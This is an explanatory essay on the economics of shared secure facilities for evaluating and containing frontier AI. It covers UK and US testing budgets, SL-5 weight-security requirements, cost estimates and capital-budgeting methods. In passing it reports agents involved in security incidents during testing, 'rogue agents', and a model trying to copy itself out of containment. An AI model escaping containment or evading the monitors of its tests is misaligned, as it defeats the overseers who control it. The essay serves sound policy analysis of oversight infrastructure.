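# Paying for shared facilities to test and contain frontier AI

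## What these facilities are and who pays for testing now

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their developers test them before release, and so do a few outside bodies. Two of these are government bodies: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Much of the testing needs only staff, software and an internet connection, but some needs a guarded building, expensive computers and a network with no outside connection, which few testers can afford on their own.

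A dedicated facility is a site built and staffed mainly for such tests and shared by several users. Whether to pay for one is about as much a question of economics as of computer security. The same money could hire testers, fund research or strengthen defences against attack, and a new site takes a year or more to be ready for testing.

### Evaluation and containment

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers typically set a task whose outcome they can check, run it many times because the model's answers vary, and count the successes. Increasingly, they test the model as an agent, using software that lets it issue commands, read the results and work for hours unattended. A test of hacking skill might start the agent on one computer in an imitation company network and record how far it gets. A test of behaviour might use the same network and record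 whether the agent stays within the part the testers allowed.

Containment means the technical and physical limits that keep a model under test from reaching outside systems and keep outsiders from reaching the model. One measure often does both. For example, running the model on machines with no outside network connection blocks traffic in both directions. But the two risks are separate, because a model that always follows instructions is still worth stealing, and an agent that nobody wants to steal can still damage other people's computers.

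### Why an ordinary connection is sometimes not enough

The cheap way to test a model is to send text to the developer's servers and read the replies. This works well for many questions, but badly for those about the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer can make its public service refuse requests for help with a weapon, but anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the model itself and could retrain it until it stopped refusing. To learn what the thief would get, testers have to retrain the model the same way and test it again. They also need the weights, or something close to them, to read the model's internal calculations while it works. A developer can do some of this for the testers, but they then have to trust the developer for part of the result.

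Giving a tester a copy of a model creates another copy that could be stolen, so a developer has little reason to share one unless the tester's computers are about as hard to break into as its own. Testers therefore need secure compute, meaning computers protected well enough to hold model weights or classified data.

Classified data can also force the same arrangement. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists chemical and biological threats among the things for CAISI to test, and some of the relevant knowledge is presumably secret. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The testers cannot type their questions into a company's web service, because a well-chosen question may reveal which step is the hard one. They also cannot show the marking scheme to staff without clearance. The model therefore has to be brought to where the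 data is held.

Tests of hacking ability need a target, so testers build a practice network. If that network has a forgotten route to the internet, an agent that finds it can attack real systems. This risk was no longer hypothetical by the autumn of 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Isolating the network removes the route but makes the test somewhat less realistic, because software designed to use the internet behaves oddly without it.

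### What is in the building

A facility of this kind would look like a small data centre with unusually strict access controls. It needs a strong electricity supply, cooling, and rooms that satisfy whichever authority protects the secrets inside. It also needs enough AI chips to run the largest current models. Testers usually need more than one copy of a model, because they run the same task dozens or hundreds of times and want the results within a week. Retraining a model takes even more chips.

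The facilities also include simulated networks that imitate offices, banks or control rooms, with servers, passwords, out-of-date software and invented employees who email one another. Staff have to reset these networks after every run and update them to match real ones, or the tests will gradually come to measure how well a model attacks networks from years ago. Monitoring equipment records every command and attempted connection, and a person with the authority to stop a run watches this activity. That person, like the engineers and the scientists who write the tests, may need a security clearance, which can take months to obtain.

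### Buying a thing and running it

The owner buys some items on that list once and pays for others every year. A town's swimming pool involves both kinds of spending. The pool, including its roof and boiler, is capital spending, meaning money for assets that last several years. Lifeguards, heating and chlorine are recurrent spending, meaning money the town needs every year. If the pool costs £10 million to build and £1 million a year to run (invented figures), then after ten years the town has spent as much on running it as on building it. A town that had the money to build the pool but not to run it could not open it.

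However, a town with £1 million a year can still teach children to swim while it has no pool, by hiring a bus and renting lanes in the next town. It has to fit around the next town's timetable, and there will be things it can't do there.

The capital costs of an AI testing site are the building, the power supply and the chips, and the recurrent costs are salaries, electricity, rent, repairs and research grants. Public budgets do not always label the two clearly, so it helps to check what each sum below pays for.

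### What Britain pays

DSIT (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, planned £66 million for AISI in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Those last four years total £240 million, which matches the settlement that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025. The annual budget falls by 9 per cent in cash terms after 2025/26, and by more after inflation. DSIT says in a footnote that the money is to maintain AISI's current operations, and it warns that all the figures in the plan are a guide because it may move funds between years.

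DSIT's table also shows how a large capital purchase affects a budget. The budget of the Met Office, the national weather service, rises from £327 million in 2026/27 to £456 million in 2027/28, then falls to £337 million. DSIT attributes the increase to a payment due on a new supercomputer. AISI's budget stays at £60 million in all four years, as you would expect if the money went on salaries and a research programme.

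On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists its purposes as research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover or how much of it was for capital spending, although it did give a period for a smaller item in the same announcement, £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute. Professional Security, a trade publication, repeated the £120 million figure in its Budget coverage, also without a period.

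AISI's annual budget depends on how the £120 million is spent. Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would raise the budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it were all spent at once on a building and chips, AISI would have to pay the new site's running costs out of the £60 million a year already planned. The stated purposes suggest that the money is probably for annual work, but the announcement does not rule out a large purchase of equipment.

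The Budget also gave £40 million to set up a National Agentic Security Unit, which Professional Security describes as a body to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. This figure also comes without a time period or a breakdown. The unit may well want its own secure rooms and computers, but its work begins after an agent has got loose, so even a well-equipped unit would not replace a place to test models beforehand. Of everything in the package, the £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab sounds most like a facility, but the Treasury describes it as using AI to detect and track biological threats and does not mention testing frontier models.

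### AISI's claim on public computers

Besides its budget, AISI has a claim on computer time. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap*, presented to Parliament in July 2025, sets out a plan to spend over £1 billion on the AI Research Resource, a group of public AI supercomputers that included Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge (Government Technology, *Compute roadmap to boost AI*). DSIT plans to increase capacity twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" (one exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations per second), using both new machines and rented cloud computing. It expects yearly investment to pass £300 million in 2029.

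Action 5 of the roadmap guarantees dedicated access for two government bodies, AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Everyone else applies for time, either through a general track or through calls tied to scientific missions. AISI decides how to use its own track, which DSIT intends for model evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and the analysis of frontier risks.

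It is hard to say how much computing this amounts to, because the guarantee comes without a percentage or a number of chips. It does spare AISI from buying every machine it needs, since the capital spending here comes out of someone else's budget.

It is less clear that these machines could replace a dedicated facility, because they are research computers that universities, start-ups and larger firms also use. DSIT writes that AISI's work calls for computing "embedded within trusted environments", and promises secure design across the whole resource as it grows. A developer worried about theft would probably still ask for much stricter separation before it put unreleased weights on them. This concern mostly doesn't apply to tests of models whose weights are already public.

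### What the United States pays

CAISI has much less money than AISI. For fiscal year 2026, Congress directed no less than $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. AISI's £60 million would be six times CAISI's maximum even if a pound were worth only one dollar.

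CAISI's workload has grown. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, and these let it evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

In June 2026 Gates and Szakal, two NIST officials, presented the administration's request to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the request at $27 million, perhaps because it adds a $17 million increase to Congress's $10 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

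CAISI would use the money to test commercial AI systems and do joint research on them, analyse Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assess the state of AI progress. Most of that work requires people and computer time. NIST funds its buildings through a separate account, "Construction of Research Facilities", for which it requested $87.8 million. Of that, $53.8 million is for annual operating costs, and the rest is for ventilation, lifts, roofs, emergency repairs and other upkeep of existing facilities. The line for construction and major renovations is zero, as it was in 2025 and 2026, so the request would not pay for a new test site even if Congress granted it in full.

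Congress had granted none of it by early December 2026. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, but none of the twelve annual spending bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. A stopgap law signed on 2 September was funding agencies until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). On 12 November, Senate appropriators released a draft of the bill that funds NIST, but the Senate had not passed it by the end of the month.

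Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, and the senator he quotes both thought another stopgap was the most likely next step. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office had sent Congress its list of exceptions for a stopgap that would run to 31 March 2027. If Congress agrees to that date and makes no exception for CAISI, the centre will be funded at roughly its 2026 rate for the first half of fiscal 2027. Anyone using the $28 million figure should first check what happened after 11 December.

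Two bills could affect testing in the longer term. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation permits spending but does not provide the money, so CAISI would still need an appropriation. The other bill, which senators from both parties reintroduced in February 2026, comes closer to providing a facility. It would set up a programme of AI testbeds using the Energy Department's national laboratories and resources at NIST and the National Science Foundation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. Because the laboratories already exist, this would be closer to using existing facilities than to building a new one.

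### The next sum

None of this money is clearly for a dedicated facility. AISI's £60 million a year and CAISI's $10 million pay for staff and research. The British supercomputers are capital spending, but AISI shares them with the country's researchers. The £120 million and £40 million of October 2026 could include both kinds of spending. Governments, developers and donors will probably be asked for more. A sum the size of AISI's increase could go towards a guarded site with its own chips, which would need money every year for as long as it stayed open. It could instead provide £40 million a year for three years for testers, grants and defences, in buildings that other people own. Is the next sum better spent on the facility or on the annual work?

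## What a secure facility costs to build and run

An American testing site with its own chips would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. The site would belong to CAISI+, an enlarged version of CAISI. The price also covers CAISI+'s other work, including warning the President about AI emergencies and funding safety research.

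At the scale testers need, chips are fairly cheap and are not the most expensive part of such a site.

### Chips, power and the building

The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 of the best AI chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models. Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, and xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000. Testers need far fewer because they mostly run finished models, which takes much less computing than training them.

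Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a large commercial data centre costs $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. This includes servers, the building, electricity, repairs, labour and taxes. The estimate assumes Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each and draw roughly 120 kilowatts. At that density, 512 chips fill about seven racks and draw a little under 0.9 megawatts, so they would cost roughly $7 million a year, and 128 chips would cost about $2 million a year.

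Electricity is a small part of the cost. A one-megawatt cluster uses about $600,000 of electricity a year, assuming Epoch's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and its allowances for cooling and idle time.

Epoch's figures are for a company building a gigawatt of capacity at once, and a small secure site would pay more per chip. Even at three times the commercial rate, 512 chips would cost about $22 million a year, while the midpoint of the memo's range for running costs is $111 million.

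A cluster of 128 chips may not be enough. Suppose a model's weights take up three terabytes (an invented figure). About 16 current chips have enough memory to hold one copy, and a few dozen could run it at a useful speed for many tests at once. Retraining needs several times as much memory, so a single retraining job could occupy most of the cluster and delay everyone else's tests.

The servers also don't last as long as the building. Epoch counts an annual cost of 24 cents for every dollar spent on servers and 13 cents for every dollar spent on the building. At a cost of capital of 8 to 10 per cent a year, that implies the servers last five or six years and the building 12 to 15. Epoch's one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year in the main case, but $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

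### What SL-5 demands

The CAISI+ memo proposes a core site at Security Level 5 (SL-5), the highest of five levels that RAND defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). That report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. An SL-5 site should withstand the most capable states even when they make stealing the model a top priority.

This is so difficult because attackers can buy software flaws that the software's maker does not know about, at prices RAND puts between $10,000 and $2.5 million each. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker who has two such flaws, but RAND warns that an attacker with many of them can get past both. A state with $1 billion to spend could buy 400 at the top price. Defenders at SL-5 therefore assume that some of their software will fail, and they put physical barriers around it.

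Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for those barriers in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers and government. The standard addresses attacks comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

In the draft, the model runs on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The weights sit in a smaller isolated area within it, the "weight enclave". Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so that a thief who gets past every other defence still can't take the weights out. The rooms follow the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence. Their walls, floor and ceiling have no gaps, and windows are banned unless a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps radio signals from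 leaking out, and special power equipment prevents outsiders from inferring what the computers are doing from the electricity they draw. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

Nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave, because every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it goes in. Testers would probably find this rule especially awkward. They would have to work in the enclave to retrain a model or study its internal calculations, and researchers who do this kind of work often change a script and rerun it many times a day. If they have to wait for approval each time, they get less done for the same salary. Slower research would therefore add to the cost of SL-5, but it doesn't appear in a construction budget.

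The draft's list of threats includes a model that tries to copy itself out, but this version has no measures specific to that threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences against spies to provide much of the protection against it.

### Whether anyone can build it yet

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, doubts that any facility meets SL-5. Its essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined, highly capable state. The essay recommends starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and estimates that full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The CAISI+ site is much closer in size to the pilots than to the full-scale sites.

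RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It presents a design for SL-5 sites that run finished models, and argues that builders could start now with proven technology. However, the design fixes the software, allows few connections and lets hardly anyone inside. These limits might suit a government office that wants to ask a model questions safely, but they would make work harder for testers who need to retrain the model or attach new tools to it every week.

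A site that opened with today's chips might also have to replace them early or add protection around them. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to keep their memory private, and chip makers' commercial security promises don't cover physical attacks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists better protection against such attacks among the research areas that need more money.

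The estimate of $155 million to $275 million therefore looks like an early guess. The memo came out in 2025, before RAND's design and the Task Force's draft standard, and that standard is still at version 0.1. The actual cost seems more likely to be above the estimate than below it.

### Why a small site pays nearly as much for protection

Most of the cost of protecting a site is fixed, because a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, whether the site has 50 chips or 500. How strong the defences need to be depends on what that copy is worth to the attacker.

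Guarding is the simplest example, because a site with twice as many chips doesn't need twice as many guards. Under the intelligence rules that the draft follows, someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. Keeping one person at a post day and night takes about five employees, allowing for weekends, holidays and illness, so a post for two takes about ten. The approved design, the system for signing code and the vetting programme also cost much the same for a small cluster as for a larger one. A smaller site does spend less on shielded cabinets for the chips and background checks for employees, but these savings aren't enough to make a very small SL-5 site cheap.

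The owner can save money by accepting a lower security level, such as SL-4, which should stop routine attacks by the most capable states but not their top-priority ones. In its 2025 advice to the White House, IFP wrote that no AI training data centre had reached even SL-4, and proposed that the Defense Department build a pilot cluster at that level.

SL-5 seems unnecessary for protecting weights at a testing site if developers still hold the same weights at below SL-4, because a thief could more easily steal the developer's copy. The case for SL-5 is stronger if the site also holds classified data about weapons, which the developer doesn't have, or if developers are about to raise their own security and the site would otherwise be the weak point. A buyer should therefore ask which tests need SL-5 before paying for it across the whole site.

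### Turning a building cost into a yearly cost

A set-up cost of $215 million and a running cost of $111 million a year (the midpoints of the memo's ranges) are hard to compare directly, because the site lasts for years. The usual solution is to imagine that the owner borrows the set-up cost and repays it in equal yearly instalments until the site wears out. If C is the set-up cost, r the interest rate and n the number of years, each instalment is:

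yearly cost = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At 3 per cent interest over ten years, each dollar of set-up cost comes to about 12 cents a year (0.03 / (1 − 1.03^−10) = 0.117), so $215 million comes to about $25 million a year. Over four years, each dollar comes to 27 cents a year, and the same site costs $58 million a year. A government that pays in cash should still include the interest, because it could have used the money elsewhere.

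| Memo's estimate | Set-up cost | Set-up per year, over ten years | Set-up per year, over four years | Running cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | $155m | $18m | $42m | $67m |
| Midpoint | $215m | $25m | $58m | $111m |
| High end | $275m | $32m | $74m | $155m |

Running costs are larger than the instalments on the building cost in every row. At the midpoint they make up about four-fifths of the total if the site lasts ten years and two-thirds if it lasts four. They are still larger at an interest rate of 10 per cent, which raises the instalments to $35 million over ten years and $68 million over four. The instalments are larger only if the site that is most expensive to build has the lowest running costs and lasts four years. It would then cost $74 million a year to pay off and $67 million to run.

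Four years is a pessimistic assumption for a whole site, because the building lasts longer than the chips. Suppose $40 million of the $215 million buys chips that last four years, and the other $175 million buys a building and security systems that last twenty (again, the split is invented). At 3 per cent, the chips cost $11 million a year and the rest costs $12 million, or about $23 million together, which is close to the ten-year figure. The four-year figure is a better estimate of the annual cost if the site closes early or a new security standard makes the building obsolete.

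### What a bigger CAISI would cost without a new site

In 2026, IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it. A limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It would run basic evaluations, write some standards and have little time to work with industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" CAISI, able to do all the tasks, would cost $84 million a year. Neither estimate includes a new secure site.

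IFP starts by estimating staff costs. It multiplies a federal salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, which gives about $350,000 per person. It then estimates how many people each task needs, using conversations with evaluation organisations and the staffing of bodies such as AISI. Developing evaluations and standards is the largest item, at $24.6 million. Monitoring the field and running evaluations costs $13.7 million, spreading the results and working with industry costs $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government costs $3.5 million.

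Those items total $52 million. IFP adds the cost of leadership and support staff, then 10 per cent for other overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of the resulting sum for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. Working backwards from the $84 million total gives a staff of about 185, with about $71 million for staff and overheads, $7 million for contracts and grants and less than $6 million for computing.

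The administration's fiscal 2027 request would pay for roughly the limited version. IFP counts CAISI's current funding as $15 million a year instead of $10 million because it includes $5 million a year from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

### Why the estimates differ

IFP's $84 million falls within the memo's range for running costs, but the two estimates cover different things. IFP's is almost entirely for staff, who would work in existing buildings and use rented computers or the developers' own services. The memo's range covers a secure site as well as staff.

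The Federation of American Scientists puts CAISI+'s technical staff at 80 to 150. Its breakdown by function suggests that they would be around three-quarters of all staff, for a total of roughly 110 to 200 people. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person per year, the total staff would cost between $37 million and $70 million a year, or about half of the memo's running costs at either end of the range. The remaining $30 million to $85 million would have to cover guards, power, repairs, extra computing and outside research.

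The memo's cheapest version can cost less to run than IFP's equipped CAISI, even though only the memo's version includes a secure site, because it has far fewer people. A government that wanted both IFP's full staff and the memo's site would pay $84 million a year for the staff and about $25 million a year in instalments for the site. The total, about $109 million a year, excludes guards and repairs.

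Both documents argue for a larger CAISI, and both methods have weak points. IFP took its multiplier of 1.8 from the ratio of internal operating costs to salaries across NIST, which has physical laboratories to run, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for a team of software testers. IFP then adds 10 per cent for overheads, which may count some costs twice. It admits that a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers. It also expects a finished set of tests to last many years before it needs major updates, which seems optimistic for tests of hacking, where both the models and the networks they attack change quickly.

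The memo's comparisons do little to test its price for CAISI+, though they make it look inexpensive. According to the memo, the Energy Department's supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge costs about $200 million to $300 million a year to operate, and a standard supercomputing facility costs the department $400 million to $600 million to build. Those machines are far larger than a cluster of 512 chips and don't have to meet SL-5, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of a small, heavily guarded site.

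CAISI+ would do some of its secret work at other departments. IAPS's summary of the memo specifies formal access to secure rooms and computers at the Energy and Defense Departments for top-secret work that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, cannot originate. The government would have to pay for some of that access as well as for the new site.

### What it costs to run the tests

A single test can cost very little compared with these sums. *CFAgentBench* (2026) gives an agent forty construction finance tasks and five attempts at each. At list prices, the full set would cost about $57 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and less than $3 with each of the open-weight models.

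Longer tasks cost more because the agent sends its growing record of the job back to the model at every step. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and over $2,200 for the most expensive model on a version that includes images. *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests agents on earth science and natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run with Claude Fable 5, $2,502 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $44 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) puts the average cost of its cheapest benchmark at $13, but it leaves Claude Opus 4.1 out of a web-browsing benchmark because the run was expected to cost about $20,000.

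Very long runs are harder to price. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to an agent, reports costs of about $50 per run for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 for Qwen3.6 Plus. It used monthly subscriptions at about $220 each for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and estimates that paying by usage might have cost around ten times more.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that costs like these can shut out small academic groups. A government can easily afford one run, but it needs many. Suppose CAISI had twenty sets of tests at $3,000 a pass and ran each ten times to allow for variation in a model's answers. That would cost $600,000 per model, or $6 million a year for ten models, which is slightly more than the entire computing budget in IFP's equipped version. Testing each model with and without its safeguards would double the bill without adding staff, which is the main problem with setting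 the computing budget as a share of staff costs.

Free or discounted access from developers would lower the bill, and so would owning the chips if testers used them enough. A site with 512 chips pays for them whether they are busy or idle, so another run on a model it already holds costs little beyond electricity and someone's time to read the results.

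## Why an all-or-nothing project cannot be judged by its next pound

The usual way to divide a budget is to ask what one more pound would achieve in each use. If another pound of research grants would do more good than another pound of salaries, the funder moves money from salaries to grants. A sensible funder pays for the best proposals first, so returns normally fall as spending rises, and each move narrows the gap. The funder stops when the last pound does the same amount of good in every use.

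Funders cannot judge a secure testing site by what their next pound buys, because the site is a lumpy programme, one that gives little or nothing until a large minimum sum has been spent. The first pound buys no testing, so a funder who followed this rule would never start, however valuable the finished site might be.

### Why half a site is little use

McGraw Hill's *Capital rationing models*, a supplement to a finance textbook, contrasts steel plate with cranes. A firm that planned to buy 1,000 tons of plate could buy 500 instead, but buying part of a crane makes little sense. A testing site's chips are like the plate, since a site with half as many would run fewer tests at once. Its defences are more like the crane. If the money covers shielding for only two of the four walls, or guards only during the day, an attacker will use the gap, and developers have little reason to send their model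 weights there.

The project is not entirely all-or-nothing, because a government could first buy Security Level 4, which is enough for some tests. But each level has a minimum price, and money beyond one level's price buys little until it covers the next. By contrast, an extra $1 million spent on salaries hires almost three testers for a year, at IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, and they can start work even if no more money follows.

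Economists call an all-or-nothing project indivisible. In standard theory, a firm finds its best plan by maximising profit at competitive prices, so it can check each small change against its price. *The Allocation of Resources in the Presence of Indivisibilities* (1994) points out that this no longer holds when large indivisible items make production cheaper at scale, and proposes a test based on quantities instead. A funder can do something similar by comparing the totals for the best plan with the facility and the best plan without it.

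### Grants against a facility

All the numbers in this example are invented. A funder has a budget of 100, which could be £100 million, and measures benefit in points. Grants yield 20 times the square root of the sum spent:

benefit of grants = 20 × √(spending on grants)

Spending the whole budget on grants therefore yields 200 points. A facility costs 60 and leaves 40 for grants, which yield 126.5 points. The funder gives up 73.5 points from grants, so the facility must be worth more than that.

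A facility that takes 60 of the funder's 100 units must be worth more than the 60 points implied by the return on the last unit of grants. That return is 10 / √(spending on grants), which is 1 point when spending is 100. It rises as the funder cuts grants, because the least valuable ones go first, and reaches almost 1.6 points per unit by the time only 40 units are left. The average loss over the 60 units is about 1.2 points per unit. A facility worth 70 points would therefore pass a test based on the last unit but leave the funder with 196.5 points instead of 200.

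Starting from the case where the facility is already funded gives the opposite error. With 40 units left for grants, one more unit would earn 1.58 points, so the 60 units spent on the facility seem to be worth 95 points in grants. That makes a facility worth 80 points look like a mistake, although the funder gets 206.5 points in total with it and 200 without it.

How much a facility must be worth to justify funding it depends on how quickly the returns on grants fall. If every unit earned 2 points, a budget of 100 would still yield 200, but the facility would have to be worth more than 120. So someone who believes many excellent proposals go unfunded should demand more from a facility than someone who thinks most good ones are already funded.

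The facility may also change what the grants achieve. *Discrete Dynamic Programming and Capital Allocation* extends methods for choosing projects to cases where the projects interact, as these two probably would. Suppose researchers with grants can use the site, and their work improves enough to yield 24 times the square root instead of 20. The remaining 40 then yields 151.8 points, and the facility needs to be worth only 48.2 in its own right. But if the site hires away some of the best researchers and the grants yield only 17 times the square root, they bring in 107.5 points, and the facility must be worth more than 92.5. This loss is easy to miss in a budget, which would show the salaries the site pays those researchers but not the value of the work they left.

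### Small budgets and pooled ones

A funder with a budget of 50 can't build the facility, however valuable it would be. It can spend the money on grants worth 141.4 points, or save it for a later year and accept the delay. With a budget above 60, a funder can build the facility, but if it can only just afford to, it has to give up its best grants.

| Budget | Benefit if all goes on grants | Benefit of grants left after building | Facility must be worth more than |
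|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141.4 | cannot build | – |
| 60 | 154.9 | 0 | 154.9 |
| 80 | 178.9 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 100 | 200.0 | 126.5 | 73.5 |
| 200 | 282.8 | 236.6 | 46.2 |

To justify the same price, the same building has to be worth more than three times as much to a funder with 60 as to one with 200. Two governments could therefore agree completely about what a facility would achieve and still be right to choose differently.

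Two funders with 50 each can build the facility if they pool their money. If they choose from the same set of grant proposals, they are like one funder with 100, and the facility must be worth more than 73.5 points. If they fund separate fields, each with its own square-root returns, the facility must be worth more. Spending all their money on grants would give them 282.8 points in total. If they each pay 30 towards the facility, they have 20 each left for grants, which gives them 178.9 points. The facility must then be worth about 104 points in total, or 52 to each funder.

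The two funders may value the facility differently, say at 90 points for the first and 30 for the second. An equal split then leaves the second funder worse off, since it gives up 52 points of grants for a gain of 30. Splitting the cost in proportion to the benefit, 45 and 15, leaves the first funder worse off, since it has only 5 left for grants and gives up 97 points for a gain of 90. A split of 42 and 18 leaves both slightly better off. Whatever the split, each funder should make its payment conditional on the other's. Otherwise, a funder that pays its 30 could be left with a half-funded facility and only 20 for grants if its partner withdraws.

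### Choosing a set of projects under a fixed budget

Most funders have more than two options. The problem of choosing among them goes back at least to Lorie and Savage's *Three Problems in Rationing Capital* (1955), and Weingartner treated it mathematically in *Mathematical programming and the analysis of capital budgeting problems* (1963). In *Methods for the Solution of the Multi-Dimensional 0/1 Knapsack Problem* (1966), Weingartner and Ness compare it to packing a camper's knapsack. Each item has a weight and a value, the knapsack can hold only so much, and the camper either takes an item or leaves it behind.

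Their model gives each project i a benefit b(i) and a cost c(t,i) in year t. The choice x(i) is 1 if the funder accepts the project and 0 if it doesn't. The funder wants to:

maximise the sum of b(i) × x(i) over all projects, while the sum of c(t,i) × x(i) stays within the budget C(t) in every year t

The limit applies to each year separately, so a one-off gift that covered the whole set-up cost would not solve the problem. Running costs would still make the project exceed the limit in every later year. Even the cheapest version of CAISI+ would cost more than twice as much to run each year as the administration requested for all of CAISI in fiscal 2027.

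A natural way to choose is to rank projects by benefit per pound and work down the list until the money runs out. With large projects this can pick the wrong set. Take a budget of 100 and three projects, again with invented numbers:

| Project | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testers | 50 | 85 | 1.7 |
| Facility | 60 | 96 | 1.6 |
| Defences against attack | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |

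Ranking selects the testers first because they have the best ratio. The remaining 50 is too little for the facility, so the funder funds the defences instead. It ends up with 145 points and 10 unspent, which is too little for anything else on the list. The facility and the defences together would have cost exactly 100 and yielded 156 points.

This hardly matters when every project is small. Ranking works well for a funder choosing among hundreds of grants that cost 1 each, because little of the budget is ever left over, but one large project is enough to make it unreliable.

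With three projects the funder can check every combination, but with thirty there are about a billion. Weingartner and Ness developed shortcuts and solved problems with as many as 105 projects, using figures from industry. One shortcut is to pretend that projects are divisible. In the example, the funder would then take all the testers and five-sixths of the facility, for 165 points. Nobody can use five-sixths of a facility, but no real combination can score more than 165. A committee that has found the 156-point plan therefore knows it could gain at most 9 more points by looking further.

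The funder should also check whether the budget is fixed. If the funder in the example could find another 10, it could afford both the testers and the facility, for 181 points. The extra money would add 25 points, or 2.5 per unit, a better ratio than that of any project on the list. Weingartner and Ness note that budget limits are often not entirely rigid, and *Solution of the Lorie-Savage and Similar Integer Programming Problems* observes that they are usually less strict than the problem as stated suggests. A funder that is slightly short of the money for a worthwhile facility should probably ask for a small increase before dropping the idea.

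Proposals also tend to arrive one at a time. *Optimal project selection* (1999) models a funder that has a fixed sum and a deadline, and must accept or reject each project as it appears. Such a funder can easily spend too much on small projects to afford a large one. If it approves every decent grant in the spring, it may have 50 left in the autumn when someone proposes a facility that costs 60. It can set a higher standard for early grants to save money for a facility, but if no good proposal for one arrives, it will have turned down useful work for nothing.

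### How sharing spreads a fixed cost

Because most of the cost of protection is fixed, each test costs less when more users share the site. If the fixed cost is F a year and each model tested adds v, the average cost per model is F / n + v for n models. For example, if F is 100 and v is 2 (invented figures), the average cost is 12 for 10 models, 4 for 50, and 3 for 100. Most of the saving comes from the first few users, so adding another developer to a site that already serves several lowers the cost per test only slightly.

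Shared costs also make it hard to say what any single test programme costs. *A Constrained Capital Budgeting Problem with Applications to Repair Kit Selection* explains that when several projects need the same activity, and performing it once serves them all, its fixed cost can't be divided among them in advance. Dividing it anyway can lead funders to reject a worthwhile project.

Suppose the facility in the grants example would house three programmes: tests of hacking worth 30 points, tests that retrain the model worth 25, and tests with classified data worth 20. Together they are worth 75, just above the 73.5 points of grants that the funder gives up. An accountant divides the 73.5 equally and assigns 24.5 to each programme. The classified tests now appear to be a net loss, so the funder drops them. The other two are then assigned 36.75 each, which is more than either is worth, so the funder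 drops those as well and loses a facility that was worth building.

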